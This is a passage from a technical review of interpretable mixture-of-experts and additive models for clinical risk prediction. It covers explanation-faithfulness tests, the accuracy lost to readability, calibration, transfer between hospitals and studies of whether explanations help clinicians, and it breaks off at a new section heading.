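| Top-ranked factors | Risk when removed | Fall | Risk when only these remain | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
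| 10% | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 15% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Average | | 0.19 | | 0.16 |

These averages are hard to interpret without a comparison to random factors, since removing any factors might change the model's prediction. If removing random factors lowers the predicted risk by 0.03 on average, the comprehensiveness gap is 0.19 − 0.03 = 0.16. If keeping only random factors lowers it by 0.45, the sufficiency gap is 0.45 − 0.16 = 0.29. Larger gaps are better on both measures.

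The tests check an explanation against the model's own prediction, so an explanation of a wrong prediction can still score well. They can also give a faithful explanation too low a score when inputs carry overlapping information, as creatinine and urea do.

### Roles and overlap between experts

Kim and colleagues used these gaps to ask whether giving experts roles, such as "unique to the notes" or "shared", makes explanations more faithful. They suspected that experts with different labels could still learn much the same thing. Their variant of I2MoE keeps a list of numbers for each piece of the input, such as part of an image, instead of one for each view, so they could remove individual pieces.

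To reduce the similarity between experts, they added a penalty to the training objective:

L = L_task + α L_roles + λ L_overlap

L_task is the prediction error, L_roles contains I2MoE's rules for the experts, and L_overlap measures how similar the experts' internal representations are. The team tried three versions of the overlap penalty:

- **Cosine:** penalises two experts whose lists of numbers for the same case point in the same or opposite directions.
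- **CKA (centred kernel alignment):** penalises two experts that arrange a batch of cases in a similar way. If each expert's list held only one number, this measure would be the squared correlation between the two numbers.
- **Barlow:** penalises correlations between different positions in two experts' lists.

One dataset was ENRICO, where the task is to identify the type of a mobile app screen from a screenshot and a simplified drawing of its layout. The team trained the model with and without the roles and the CKA penalty:

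| Roles | Overlap penalty | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16.45 | 13.50 |
| Yes | No | 13.21 | 8.76 |
| No | Yes | 17.53 | 10.01 |
| Yes | Yes | 29.05 | 16.17 |

The scores appear to be percentage points of predicted probability. Roles alone lowered both gaps. The fall in comprehensiveness, from 16.45 to 13.21, is close to the variation between training runs, so it is only weak evidence that roles do harm, but it does not support the idea that naming the experts makes an explanation more faithful. The large improvement came only when the team combined roles with the overlap penalty.

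The other datasets were MIMIC-IV, where the model predicted death from laboratory values, notes and diagnosis codes, and a set of film posters and plot summaries. These are the comprehensiveness gaps, with the standard deviation over three training runs:

| Dataset | No penalty | Cosine | CKA | Barlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App screens | 13.21 ± 2.94 | 22.39 ± 4.60 | 29.05 ± 11.44 | 22.68 ± 8.78 |
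| MIMIC-IV | 3.31 ± 1.42 | 5.55 ± 4.04 | 8.83 ± 2.97 | 5.28 ± 1.27 |
| Films | 20.37 ± 2.59 | 27.06 ± 4.92 | 24.70 ± 1.20 | 24.79 ± 2.82 |

Every penalty raised the gap on every dataset, and the sufficiency gap also rose in all nine comparisons. The hospital scores are by far the lowest. Without a penalty, removing the top-ranked pieces of a patient's record changed the prediction by 4.65 points on average, compared with 1.33 for random pieces. With the CKA penalty, the figures were 9.97 and 1.14, which is an improvement, but the effect of removing the top-ranked pieces is still small. The ranking may be missing important evidence, or the evidence may be spread over many pieces that can replace one another, but this test can't show which.

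The results do not fully support overlap between experts as the cause of unfaithful explanations. On MIMIC-IV, the average CKA between experts was about 0.43 without a penalty. The Barlow penalty reduced it most, to 0.13, but produced the smallest gain in comprehensiveness. The CKA penalty reduced it only to 0.30 and produced the largest gain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that separation between experts does not fully determine faithfulness.

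Assigned roles may not be necessary either. When the team applied the CKA penalty to a standard mixture without them, the mixture's comprehensiveness gap on the app screens rose from 20.24 to 28.97, almost the same as that of the model with roles.

### Whether the correct expert gets the weight

Kim and colleagues tested whether the experts' labels are correct, which the gaps do not measure, using their artificial data with two views. These data also included sets where the answer lay in one view or in both. The table shows the average gate weight of the expert with the matching label. An even split would give each expert 25 per cent.

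| Where the answer lay | Weight without penalty | Weight with CKA penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the first view | 30.7% | 41.6% |
| Only in the second view | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| In both views | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| Only in their combination | 16.1% | 27.0% |

The penalty moved weight to the correct expert in every case, but the other three experts together still kept 58 to 73 per cent of the total weight. When the answer lay only in the combination, the correct expert received barely more than an even share. A reader who relied on the weights to tell where the answer lay would be badly misled, even though each dataset contained only one kind of information.

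This test also used strong penalties, with λ between 3 and 10, whereas the CKA version on MIMIC-IV used 0.1. The improvement on artificial data is therefore weak evidence about whether the hospital model's labels match what its experts do.

### How much the removal scores can bear

Three training runs are few for results that vary so much. The CKA improvement would not be significant at the 5 per cent level on either the app screens or MIMIC-IV in a t-test that uses the published means and standard deviations and treats the runs as independent. The improvement is more credible because its direction is consistent across datasets than it would be from any one comparison, though the comparisons share data and baseline models.

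The choice of penalty strength also favours the new method. Kim and colleagues tried 18 values of λ for each version, discarded those that lowered predictive performance by more than 2 percentage points, and chose the one with the largest comprehensiveness gap on validation data. The model without a penalty had no comparable search. The final scores come from separate test data, which guards against scores inflated by a value that happened to suit the validation cases. But the same trained networks were used for both, so a network that scored well through a lucky training run would probably score well again on the test data. The sufficiency results offer some reassurance, because the team did not use them to choose λ.

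A more basic problem is that Kim and colleagues replaced each removed piece with its average value, which can produce combinations that no real record contains. A large change in the prediction may then result from the unrealistic data. Their comparison with random removal helps address this. With the penalty, the effect of removing top-ranked pieces on MIMIC-IV doubled while the effect of random removal stayed almost constant, so the penalty did not simply make the model more sensitive to any missing data.

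Hsia and colleagues showed how far such scores can depart from the quality of the explanations. They added a detector to a text classifier that recognised when the test had removed words. The system then worked as follows:

1. If the text was complete, it returned the original model's prediction.
2. If the highlighted words were missing, it set its confidence in the original answer to 0.
3. If only the highlighted words remained, it set that confidence to 1.

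On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlighted words for every complete review stayed the same. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, higher than any of the three real explanation methods had scored on the unmodified model.

Nothing suggests that Kim and colleagues manipulated their scores in this way. However, I2MoE's role training gives the experts records in which random numbers replace a view, so it directly shapes how the model reacts to damaged data. A change in the score after training could come partly from that reaction.

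The proposed repairs have their own problems. Researchers can retrain the model on data without the named factors, but Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one the researchers wanted to explain. The same group also shows that a model can get the best possible score on the separate evaluation network of Jethani and colleagues by encoding its answer in the explanation.

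Comparing different kinds of model is harder still. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) had earlier compared the same variant of I2MoE, without the overlap penalty, with an ordinary transformer. Removing the top-ranked pieces reduced the mixture's performance more on all three of their non-clinical datasets, which they interpreted as greater faithfulness. The larger fall could also have occurred because the mixture's predictions depended on fewer pieces, even if its ranking was no more accurate.

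That study also tested pairs of pieces, such as a word and part of an image, that seemed to matter only in combination. On film data, removing the pairs with the highest interaction scores lowered F1 to 0.560, compared with 0.570 for random pairs from the same pool. On tweets labelled for hate speech, accuracy was 0.6798 after removing the highest-scoring pairs and 0.6796 after removing random ones, so the highest-scoring pairs mattered no more than the random ones. The paper nevertheless describes the effect as consistent across all its datasets.

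### What the tests leave out

Kim and colleagues scored an attribution method that they ran on the trained network, not the gate weights alone. The method combines which pieces each expert attends to with how sensitive the prediction is to that attention. The gate weights affect the result because they scale each expert's contribution to the prediction. But the method ranks pieces separately within each view, so the test does not show whether the notes matter more than the laboratory values, which many readers would want to learn from a gate weight.

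The method also traces the prediction back through the experts' attention, which does not affect the gate weights. A piece of the input that acts mainly by changing the gate weights could therefore rank low even though removing it would alter the prediction. The attribution method could thus make a model's explanation less faithful, even if its experts had clearly specialised.

Research on attention gives a reason to test directly whether gate weights are faithful explanations. Like a gate weight, an attention weight multiplies something the model uses in its calculation. Yet *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that, in networks that read text in order, attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, including the effect of removing the word. The correlations were stronger in a simpler network, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has established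 how strong they should be.

Some developers design their models so that an expert's weight reflects its importance. Schwab and colleagues trained their gate so that each expert's weight matched how much the error rose without that expert. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, gives more weight to experts with larger total SHAP values for the case. This defines the weight clearly, but the team found that SHAP values were not automatically a reliable guide for weighting experts. The weights depended strongly on how the team reduced each expert's many SHAP values to one number.

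A direct test would hide each view in turn for every patient and compare the resulting changes in the prediction with the gate weights. Hooman and colleagues' route masking is similar, and it showed that the weight for acute cerebrovascular disease was misleading. However, they compare the weights and changes by condition rather than by patient, and they do not calculate a faithfulness score.

Hooman and colleagues' results for lung conditions show why hiding one view at a time is not always enough. Average F1 across six conditions fell from 0.40 to 0.31 without X-rays and to 0.33 without notes. They point out that the notes include details from radiology reports, so each source may partly replace the other. They would also need to hide both at once for these conditions to find out how much the predictions depend on what the two sources share.

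## What the designs cost in accuracy

A model that has to be readable may predict less accurately than an unrestricted one. The loss is the gap in accuracy between the readable model and the best unrestricted model on the same data. Comparing a mixture with logistic regression does not measure this loss, because logistic regression is readable too. If a study includes only weak unrestricted models, the loss will look smaller than it is.

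The accuracy lost also depends on how much of the model has to be readable. In the mammography experiment, the mixture of views predicted at least as well as a single network on the joined features, and the three stroke designs came within 0.01 AUROC of XGBoost. But those mixtures used neural experts, so their results do not show how much accuracy a model would lose if formulas that a doctor can read replaced a neural network.

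### How the cost grows with readability

Ismail and colleagues compared several degrees of readability on one dataset, the daily sales of 1,115 shops. The table gives the typical error of each model:

| Model | What a person can read | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Everything | 1,499 |
| Neural additive model | Everything | 1,497 |
| One soft decision tree | Everything | 1,181 |
| Linear experts, linear gate | Everything | 1,299 |
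| Tree experts, linear gate | Everything | 821 |
| Tree experts, neural gate | The experts | 548 |
| Tree experts with a neural network as a fallback | The experts, for 43% of cases | 452 |
| Neural network | Nothing | 458 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | Nothing | 491 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Nothing | 568 |

The best fully readable mixture had an error 79 per cent higher than the neural network's. With a neural gate, the difference fell to 20 per cent. About three quarters of the extra error therefore came from requiring a readable gate, which suggests that much of the difficulty in this task was choosing the right tree for each case.

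The choice of baseline affects the measured loss of accuracy just as much. The mixture with the neural gate had a lower error than XGBoost, which was the weakest of the unrestricted models that the team tried. A comparison with XGBoost alone would therefore have shown no loss.

The difference between errors of 452 and 458 is too small to count as an improvement, because results for that mixture varied by about 14. The mixture could still give 43 per cent of cases a readable formula with no measurable loss of accuracy overall. The neural network predicted the other 57 per cent, and a neural gate assigned each case to a formula or the network.

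Ismail and colleagues also measured the errors separately for the two sets of cases:

| Cases | Neural network | One soft tree | Mixture without the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the neural network | 570 | 1,292 | 842 |
| Sent to a readable expert | 121 | 92 | 98 |

Even a single soft tree was more accurate than the neural network on the easier cases. Some of these may have been days when a shop was closed, since the data include such days and their sales are presumably zero. Readability reduced accuracy only on the harder cases. If a clinical model behaved in the same way, its average loss of accuracy would understate the loss for the patients whose risk is hardest to judge.

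### Tests too easy to reveal a cost

On breast cancer data, Ismail and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.999 for two linear experts with a linear gate, compared with 0.997 for a deep network and 0.992 for XGBoost. The readable model scored highest, but plain regression already had 0.995, so a more flexible model had almost no room to improve. The team also took the competitors' scores from other publications instead of rerunning those models, so differences of a few thousandths could come from different test patients.

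Their test on credit scores is more informative because plain regression does badly there, with an error of 4.34 points. The deep network's error was 3.32 points and the readable mixture's was 3.37, about 1.4 per cent higher, though these competitors' scores also came from elsewhere.

The mixtures also won most of the forecasting tests, but in several of those a single linear regression beat every deep network, so the deep networks were weak competitors for that kind of data.

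### Tables of health data

*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. One side expects simpler models to predict less accurately. The other, whose leading proponents include the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, holds that this loss is rare in practice and that developers should prefer transparent models by default. The second side often cites the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which slightly outperformed random forests.

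A modern version of that model is the explainable boosting machine, which builds the curve for each factor from many small trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested this on 442,067 respondents to a United States health survey. Ten models had to identify the people who had ever had a heart attack. These are the AUROCs of five of them:

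| Model | All 39 factors | Without two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| TabICL, a network pretrained on other tables | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

The two factors were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan. Both can be consequences of a heart attack, so they help a model recognise people whom doctors have already diagnosed. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst of the ten models. In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise call for shifting attention from the choice of model to the quality of the data.

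With those factors removed, the readable model was within 0.001 of the best model. Logistic regression was within 0.004, so flexible models could gain very little on this survey. The study is strong evidence that readability barely reduces accuracy on data of this kind, but weaker evidence about intensive care, where measurements may interact more.

Reviews of clinical models support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* cites a review by Christodoulou and colleagues that found inconclusive evidence that machine learning beats logistic regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from clot removal. Regression models had an average AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87),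 and machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). Those averages come from different studies with different patients, so they do not directly measure the loss in accuracy. Small samples may explain much of the wider range, according to the review.

Comparisons on the same data are more useful. *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* found that logistic regression ranked patients with HIV slightly better than random forests and other methods did. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but the difference was limited.

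Even a limited loss of accuracy can matter in medicine. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether a hospital can accept the loss depends on how it uses the predictions. The same paper advises developers to start with a simple model, move to additive models and then to more complex ones, and measure the gain at each step.

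Developers may also need to try more than one readable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, generally led. For classification, which includes most clinical risk prediction, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably indicate which method would do best. A poor score from one readable model therefore does not show that readability reduces accuracy. The benchmark included no black boxes, so it cannot measure how much accuracy readable models lose by comparison. Methods designed to produce very short models took considerably longer to train.

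### Images, text and combinations of factors

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable additive model, and treats the difference as a real loss. It favours keeping the black box and adding post-hoc explanations, because predictors built from those explanations came close to the black box's accuracy. This is reasonable where average accuracy is the main concern, but similar accuracy does not guarantee that the explanation for a particular patient is right.

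According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose the most accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of several factors, but they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. On the shop data, replacing linear regression's straight lines with flexible curves reduced the error only from 1,499 to 1,497, while a neural network reached 458. Unless the team trained the additive model badly, nearly all of the neural network's advantage came from combinations of factors. A gate can recover some of the lost accuracy, as Neural Additive Experts did on hospital data, but the resulting bands are harder to read than single curves.

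In an image model, a coefficient for a single pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. Developers therefore often use a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates named concepts, such as an irregular border, and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that this often reduces accuracy, because the prediction cannot use anything in the image that the concepts don't describe. Some developers let extra, unnamed information bypass the concepts, which recovers accuracy but leaves part of the prediction unexplained, much like the neural fallback in the shop model.

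Accuracy also depends on the length of the explanation. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), whose tests include images of skin lesions, accuracy always rose as the explanations became longer. Choosing concepts was difficult too, because some of those that language models generated for the skin images, such as "warm to the touch", could not be seen in any image.

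Text should present a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A model that adds up a score for each word would give "pneumonia" the same score in "signs of pneumonia" and "no signs of pneumonia", and the totals would differ only by a fixed score for "no". This is a reason to expect lower accuracy on clinical notes, but only a direct comparison could measure any loss.

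### Following a rule unless accuracy suffers

One way to manage the cost is to set a limit on it. Pradier, Zazo and colleagues (2021), in *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts*, combine a rule that doctors already use with a classifier trained on data. The model follows the rule as often as it can without exceeding a chosen loss of accuracy. Its prediction is

p(x) = ρ(x) r(x) + (1 − ρ(x)) f(x)

where r(x) is the rule's answer, f(x) is the classifier's and ρ(x) is the gate weight on the rule. If the rule does not cover a patient, the model uses the classifier alone. Training has two stages:

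1. Train the gate and the classifier for accuracy alone, and record the resulting error, L*.
2. Train them again, raising the weight on the rule as far as possible while keeping the error at or below (1 + ε)L*.

In the second stage, the gate is trained to minimise −Σ log ρ(x) over the training patients, where ρ(x) is the weight on the rule for patient x. A patient with a weight of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, while one with a weight of 0.1 adds 2.30, so the gate is strongly penalised for giving the rule very little weight for any patient. The classifier is still trained to minimise prediction error, so it adapts to the patients the gate assigns to it.

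Pradier and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so if the first stage ends with an error of 0.60, the second may raise it to as much as 0.66. This error is a training measure of how well the probabilities fit the outcomes. They note that ε does not translate directly into a particular level of performance, so a hospital could not use it to guarantee, for example, that AUROC would fall by no more than 0.01.

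The model was tested on two tasks. One was to predict whether a new drug combination would suppress HIV for at least 40 days, in 36,780 patients who had already had three or more treatments. The other was to predict whether doctors would prescribe an antipsychotic to a patient with depression, using records of 3,865 people. Under the rule for depression, patients with anxiety or insomnia should get the drug, and those who are overweight should not.

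| | AUROC, HIV | Average weight on the rules, HIV | AUROC, depression | Average weight on the rule, depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression alone | 0.64 | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.69 | 53% | 0.71 | 31% |
| Preferential mixture | 0.74 | 62% | 0.72 | 48% |

Relying more on the rules did not reduce AUROC in either task, and for HIV it rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The second stage permits a larger error, but the classifier keeps minimising the error, so the rise may come from this additional training or from less overfitting. The only model without rules was a logistic regression, so these results do not show how far the mixture falls short of an unrestricted model.

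In the depression task, a recommendation counts as right if it matches what the doctor prescribed. The rule alone matched for 49.9 per cent of patients, but some of the mismatches may be cases where the doctor ignored good advice.

The gate is linear, so a reader can see which factors favour the rule. For HIV, however, the published lists of the ten leading factors before and after the second stage have none in common, so the preference built into training changed the explanation completely. Pradier and colleagues highlight lipodystrophy, an abnormal distribution of body fat, as a condition that favours human judgement. Its coefficient is 0.0012 with a variation of 0.007 between training runs, so even its sign is uncertain.

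### A neural network as a teacher

Another approach starts from the idea that readable models sometimes predict poorly because training fails to find a good version of them. Seo and Li, in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net* (2024), use a deep network to help train a mixture of linear models with a linear gate, then discard the deep network. The method works as follows:

1. The deep network processes each case in several layers. At every layer, the method sorts the cases into a few clusters. With two clusters at each of three layers, there are eight possible combinations.
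2. Trainable switches merge these combinations into a small number of groups, each with its own linear expert. The network, the switches and the experts train together to predict the outcome.
3. A linear gate then learns to assign cases to the same groups using only readable factors, while the experts train again.

The last step minimises

L = (1/n) Σ [ L_pred + λ K(w, v) ]

where L_pred is the prediction error, w contains the deep network's group weights for a case, v contains the linear gate's weights, and K measures how far v departs from w. If the network's weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the gate's are 0.6 and 0.4, K is 0.23. It is zero when they match. The gate thus receives a target for every case, which an ordinary mixture has to discover by trial and error.

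The two clinical tests were to predict survival with melanoma, a skin cancer, and to detect Parkinson's disease from recordings of the voice. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Melanoma | Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.739 | 0.765 |
| Random forest | 0.724 | 0.760 |
| Neural network | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| SEE-Net with the deep network still choosing the group | 0.720 | 0.815 |
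| SEE-Net, final readable version | 0.761 | 0.778 |

On melanoma, both readable models beat all the unrestricted ones. The neural network scored 0.986 on its training data, so it had largely memorised those patients, and the limits on a readable model help prevent this. On Parkinson's disease, readability lowered the score by 0.037 compared with the best model, but the data covered only 252 people and scores varied by about 0.05 between test sets.

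Seo and Li's tests on the clinical data do not support their claim that SEE-Net consistently outperforms logistic regression by a notable margin (p = 0.34 and 0.43). The deep network may have helped, but a hospital with similar data could use a single logistic regression with little loss of accuracy that the study could detect.

The cost was clearer on images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.775 when the linear gate replaced the deep network in choosing the group. Even the final version was not fully readable, because its inputs were the responses of learned image filters, not named features. A model restricted to features a person could name might have done worse.

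### Fewer patients for each expert

A mixture that divides patients into groups leaves each expert with less data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and a model uses ten factors. A single logistic regression has ten deaths for each coefficient. If five experts serve groups of equal size and risk, each has 20 deaths, or two per coefficient, and is more likely to fit noise in the data.

The review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* reports that developers often neglect this problem even for single models. In a mixture, AUROC for the whole population can hide the problem because a small group has little effect on it. In the cardiogenic shock study, group E had 75 of 28,304 patients and about eight deaths, so its expert could have been badly wrong without noticeably changing the model's AUROC.

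The mixture tested by Chatterjee and colleagues fell well short of a random forest on a dataset of 208 sonar signals with 60 measurements each. Its accuracy was at most 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the forest. The mixture's leading expert, quadratic analysis, has to estimate 3,780 averages, variances and covariances for two classes with 60 measurements. On 3,810 grains of rice with seven measurements each, the mixture matched the forest. It also did well on only 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, so the size of the dataset was not the only influence.

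Soft routing can reduce the problem by letting experts learn from patients outside their own group, as ExpertNet does. The experts then become more alike, so a doctor learns less from knowing which group a patient belongs to.

### Calibration

Two models with the same AUROC can predict very different risks. In the heart attack study, several models had average gaps of 23 to 29 percentage points between predicted and observed risk, although only 5.7 per cent of respondents had had a heart attack. Bin Tareaf and colleagues traced this to a common training technique that gives extra weight to the rarer outcome. Without it, the readable model's average gap was 0.3 points. An adjustment after training also reduced every model's gap to 0.5 points or less and left its ranking of patients essentially unchanged.

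A readable model can still be inaccurate. An additive model, for example, can show exactly how each factor contributed to a predicted risk of 35 per cent when the true risk is 6 per cent.

A mixture's calibration needs a separate check for each expert. Suppose the model gives everyone in two equal groups a risk of 10 per cent, while 5 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second have the outcome. The model is calibrated on average, but it overestimates the risk in the first group and underestimates it in the second. Correcting the final risk can also make the explanation inconsistent with the prediction. In the tumour example, the contributions of 0.56 and 0.09 add up to 0.65. If a later adjustment changes the risk to 0.40, the contributions no longer add up to the risk that the doctor sees, so a display would have to include the adjustment.

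When everybody had the same cut-off for action, the readable model in the heart attack study detected 89.0 per cent of men's heart attacks but only 75.4 per cent of women's. The team reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing the terms that involved sex and adjusting the baseline for each sex. Using separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well and did not require a readable model, since it also worked for XGBoost.

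### Performance at other hospitals

Most of these accuracy losses were measured on patients from the same source as the training data. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* lists AUROCs of 0.677 to 0.993 for logistic regressions on the data used to develop them, and warns against treating them as estimates for independent populations. The MIMIC-IV studies test on separate patients, but from the same Boston hospital as the training patients.

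Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models, unchanged, to 430,755 respondents from the following year's survey, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. This is good evidence that performance is stable over time, but much weaker evidence that it would hold when the models move between hospitals, because respondents in both years answered the same questions in the same country, and the team had excluded factors not in both years' core questionnaires.

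A mixture can fail in a new hospital even if every expert's formula still holds, because the gate can send patients to the wrong expert. If ExpertNet's sepsis groups do depend partly on who had a blood-gas test, its gate might send low-risk patients to the wrong expert in a hospital that tests everyone. A developer can look for this by comparing each expert's share of patients in the original and new hospitals, then checking each expert's calibration in the new one.

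Differences between hospitals also affect how to interpret a loss of AUROC. For instance, deleting the asthma rule from the pneumonia model would have lowered its AUROC but made it safer for deciding whom to admit. If an unrestricted model scores higher because it has learned more patterns that depend on how patients were treated, it will lose part of its advantage over a readable model when treatment changes.

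## Whether the explanations help clinicians

An explanation can be faithful, and cost little accuracy, and still be of no use to the doctor who reads it. Whether it is useful depends on the aim. It might help the doctor to:

- predict what the model would do with different data
- notice when the model is wrong
- give better care

An explanation can help clinicians predict a model's output without helping them recognise its errors or improve care. A doctor who saw the negative asthma coefficient in the pneumonia model could correctly predict that adding asthma to a patient's record would lower the estimated risk. To recognise this as an error, the doctor would also have to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Even then, recognising the error would improve care only if the doctor would otherwise have sent the patient home. Conversely, a plain warning that the model is unreliable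 for people with asthma could prevent a mistake without helping anyone predict the model's output.

### Predicting how a mixture responds

Ismail and colleagues tested the first aim with their data on shop sales. They collected 77 judgements from 15 participants, who saw the details of one shop on one day along with two explanations. One gave the coefficients of the linear expert that the mixture had selected, and the other SHAP values for a neural network. Participants said whether a change in the data would raise each model's prediction, lower it or leave it the same. They were right 69 per cent of the time with the mixture's explanation and 42 per cent with SHAP. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

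The two explanations described different models, so the result does not separate the quality of the explanation from the simplicity of the model. In a linear formula, the sign of a coefficient gives the direction of the response, as long as the gate does not switch to another expert. A neural network can respond to the same factor in opposite directions for different shops. The simpler model's typical error was also nearly three times the network's. A fairer test would apply SHAP to the mixture, so that both explanations described the same predictions.

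The instructions also put SHAP at a disadvantage. According to them, a positive value means sales rise as the factor rises, which is true of a coefficient but not of a SHAP value. A SHAP value measures how far the factor's current value moved the prediction from a baseline. In the published example, the shop had 712 customers and the SHAP value for customers was −0.82, so having only 712 customers lowered the prediction. The sample question appears to be about what would happen with 800 customers. A participant who followed the instructions would answer that predicted sales would fall, but a sensible sales model would almost certainly predict a rise.

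Even with the mixture's explanation, participants were wrong roughly three times in ten. The example display lists 30 coefficients, several rounded to 0.00, and omits the gate's formula.

Participants also said they trusted the mixture's explanation more in 87 per cent of cases and SHAP's more in 6.5 per cent, and that they trusted neither in the rest. Both models had predicted every example correctly, so participants had no errors to catch.

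### Teachers' ratings of InterpretCC

Swamy and colleagues studied teachers' preferences rather than clinicians'. They recruited 56 teachers online and asked them to imagine helping with a difficult master's-level course in digital signal processing. For each of four students, the teachers read four models' predictions of whether the student would pass, each with an explanation, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

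Two of the models were the versions of InterpretCC, feature gating and group routing. The others were a neural additive model and a self-explaining neural network, which forms its own concepts from the data. The overall score weights the five qualities by how important the teachers considered them:

| Quality | Feature gating | Group routing | Self-explaining network | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
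| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Helps to judge whether to trust the model | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Helps to give the student feedback | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Complete | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Concise | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Overall | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.20 |

The teachers preferred feature gating, which only lists the factors used. Group routing, the mixture-of-experts version, scored only 0.03 higher overall than the self-explaining network and had the lowest completeness score.

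The displays also differed greatly in length. For one student, feature gating showed two factors over four weeks, and group routing showed a single group, "proactivity". The self-explaining network's display included all 180 weekly values, spread over five concepts. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they had to heavily rework the two competing models' explanations, and that the presentation may have influenced the ratings.

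The researchers did not tell the teachers how accurate the models were or which students had really passed, to avoid biasing the ratings. The teachers therefore could not learn whether an explanation had made them trust a wrong prediction. No one tested the feedback the teachers thought they could give, either. A student who spends little time on problems may be likely to fail, but telling the student to spend longer on them might not help.

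### Clinicians and biased models

No published study appears to have tested whether explanations from a mixture of experts or a mixture of views help clinicians make better decisions. In their stroke study, Park and colleagues leave meaningful explanations for individual patients to future work.

The closest strong evidence concerns heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a model's prediction. Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues tested them in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

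Every participant saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from models that the team had deliberately biased. About half also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray with each prediction. Without any model, participants' diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
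| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the models were biased, adding heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which pointed to the model's shortcut, but such warnings did not restore clinicians' accuracy. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

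A mixture of short formulas might help clinicians more, because a doctor can question a large coefficient for "aged 80 or over" more easily than a coloured patch over the ribs. A mixture of views could help them less, because a gate weight of 0.9 on the X-ray would seem reasonable for a patient struggling to breathe and would not show that the expert relied on the bones instead of the lungs. Neither possibility has been tested.

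### Smaller studies from 2025 and 2026

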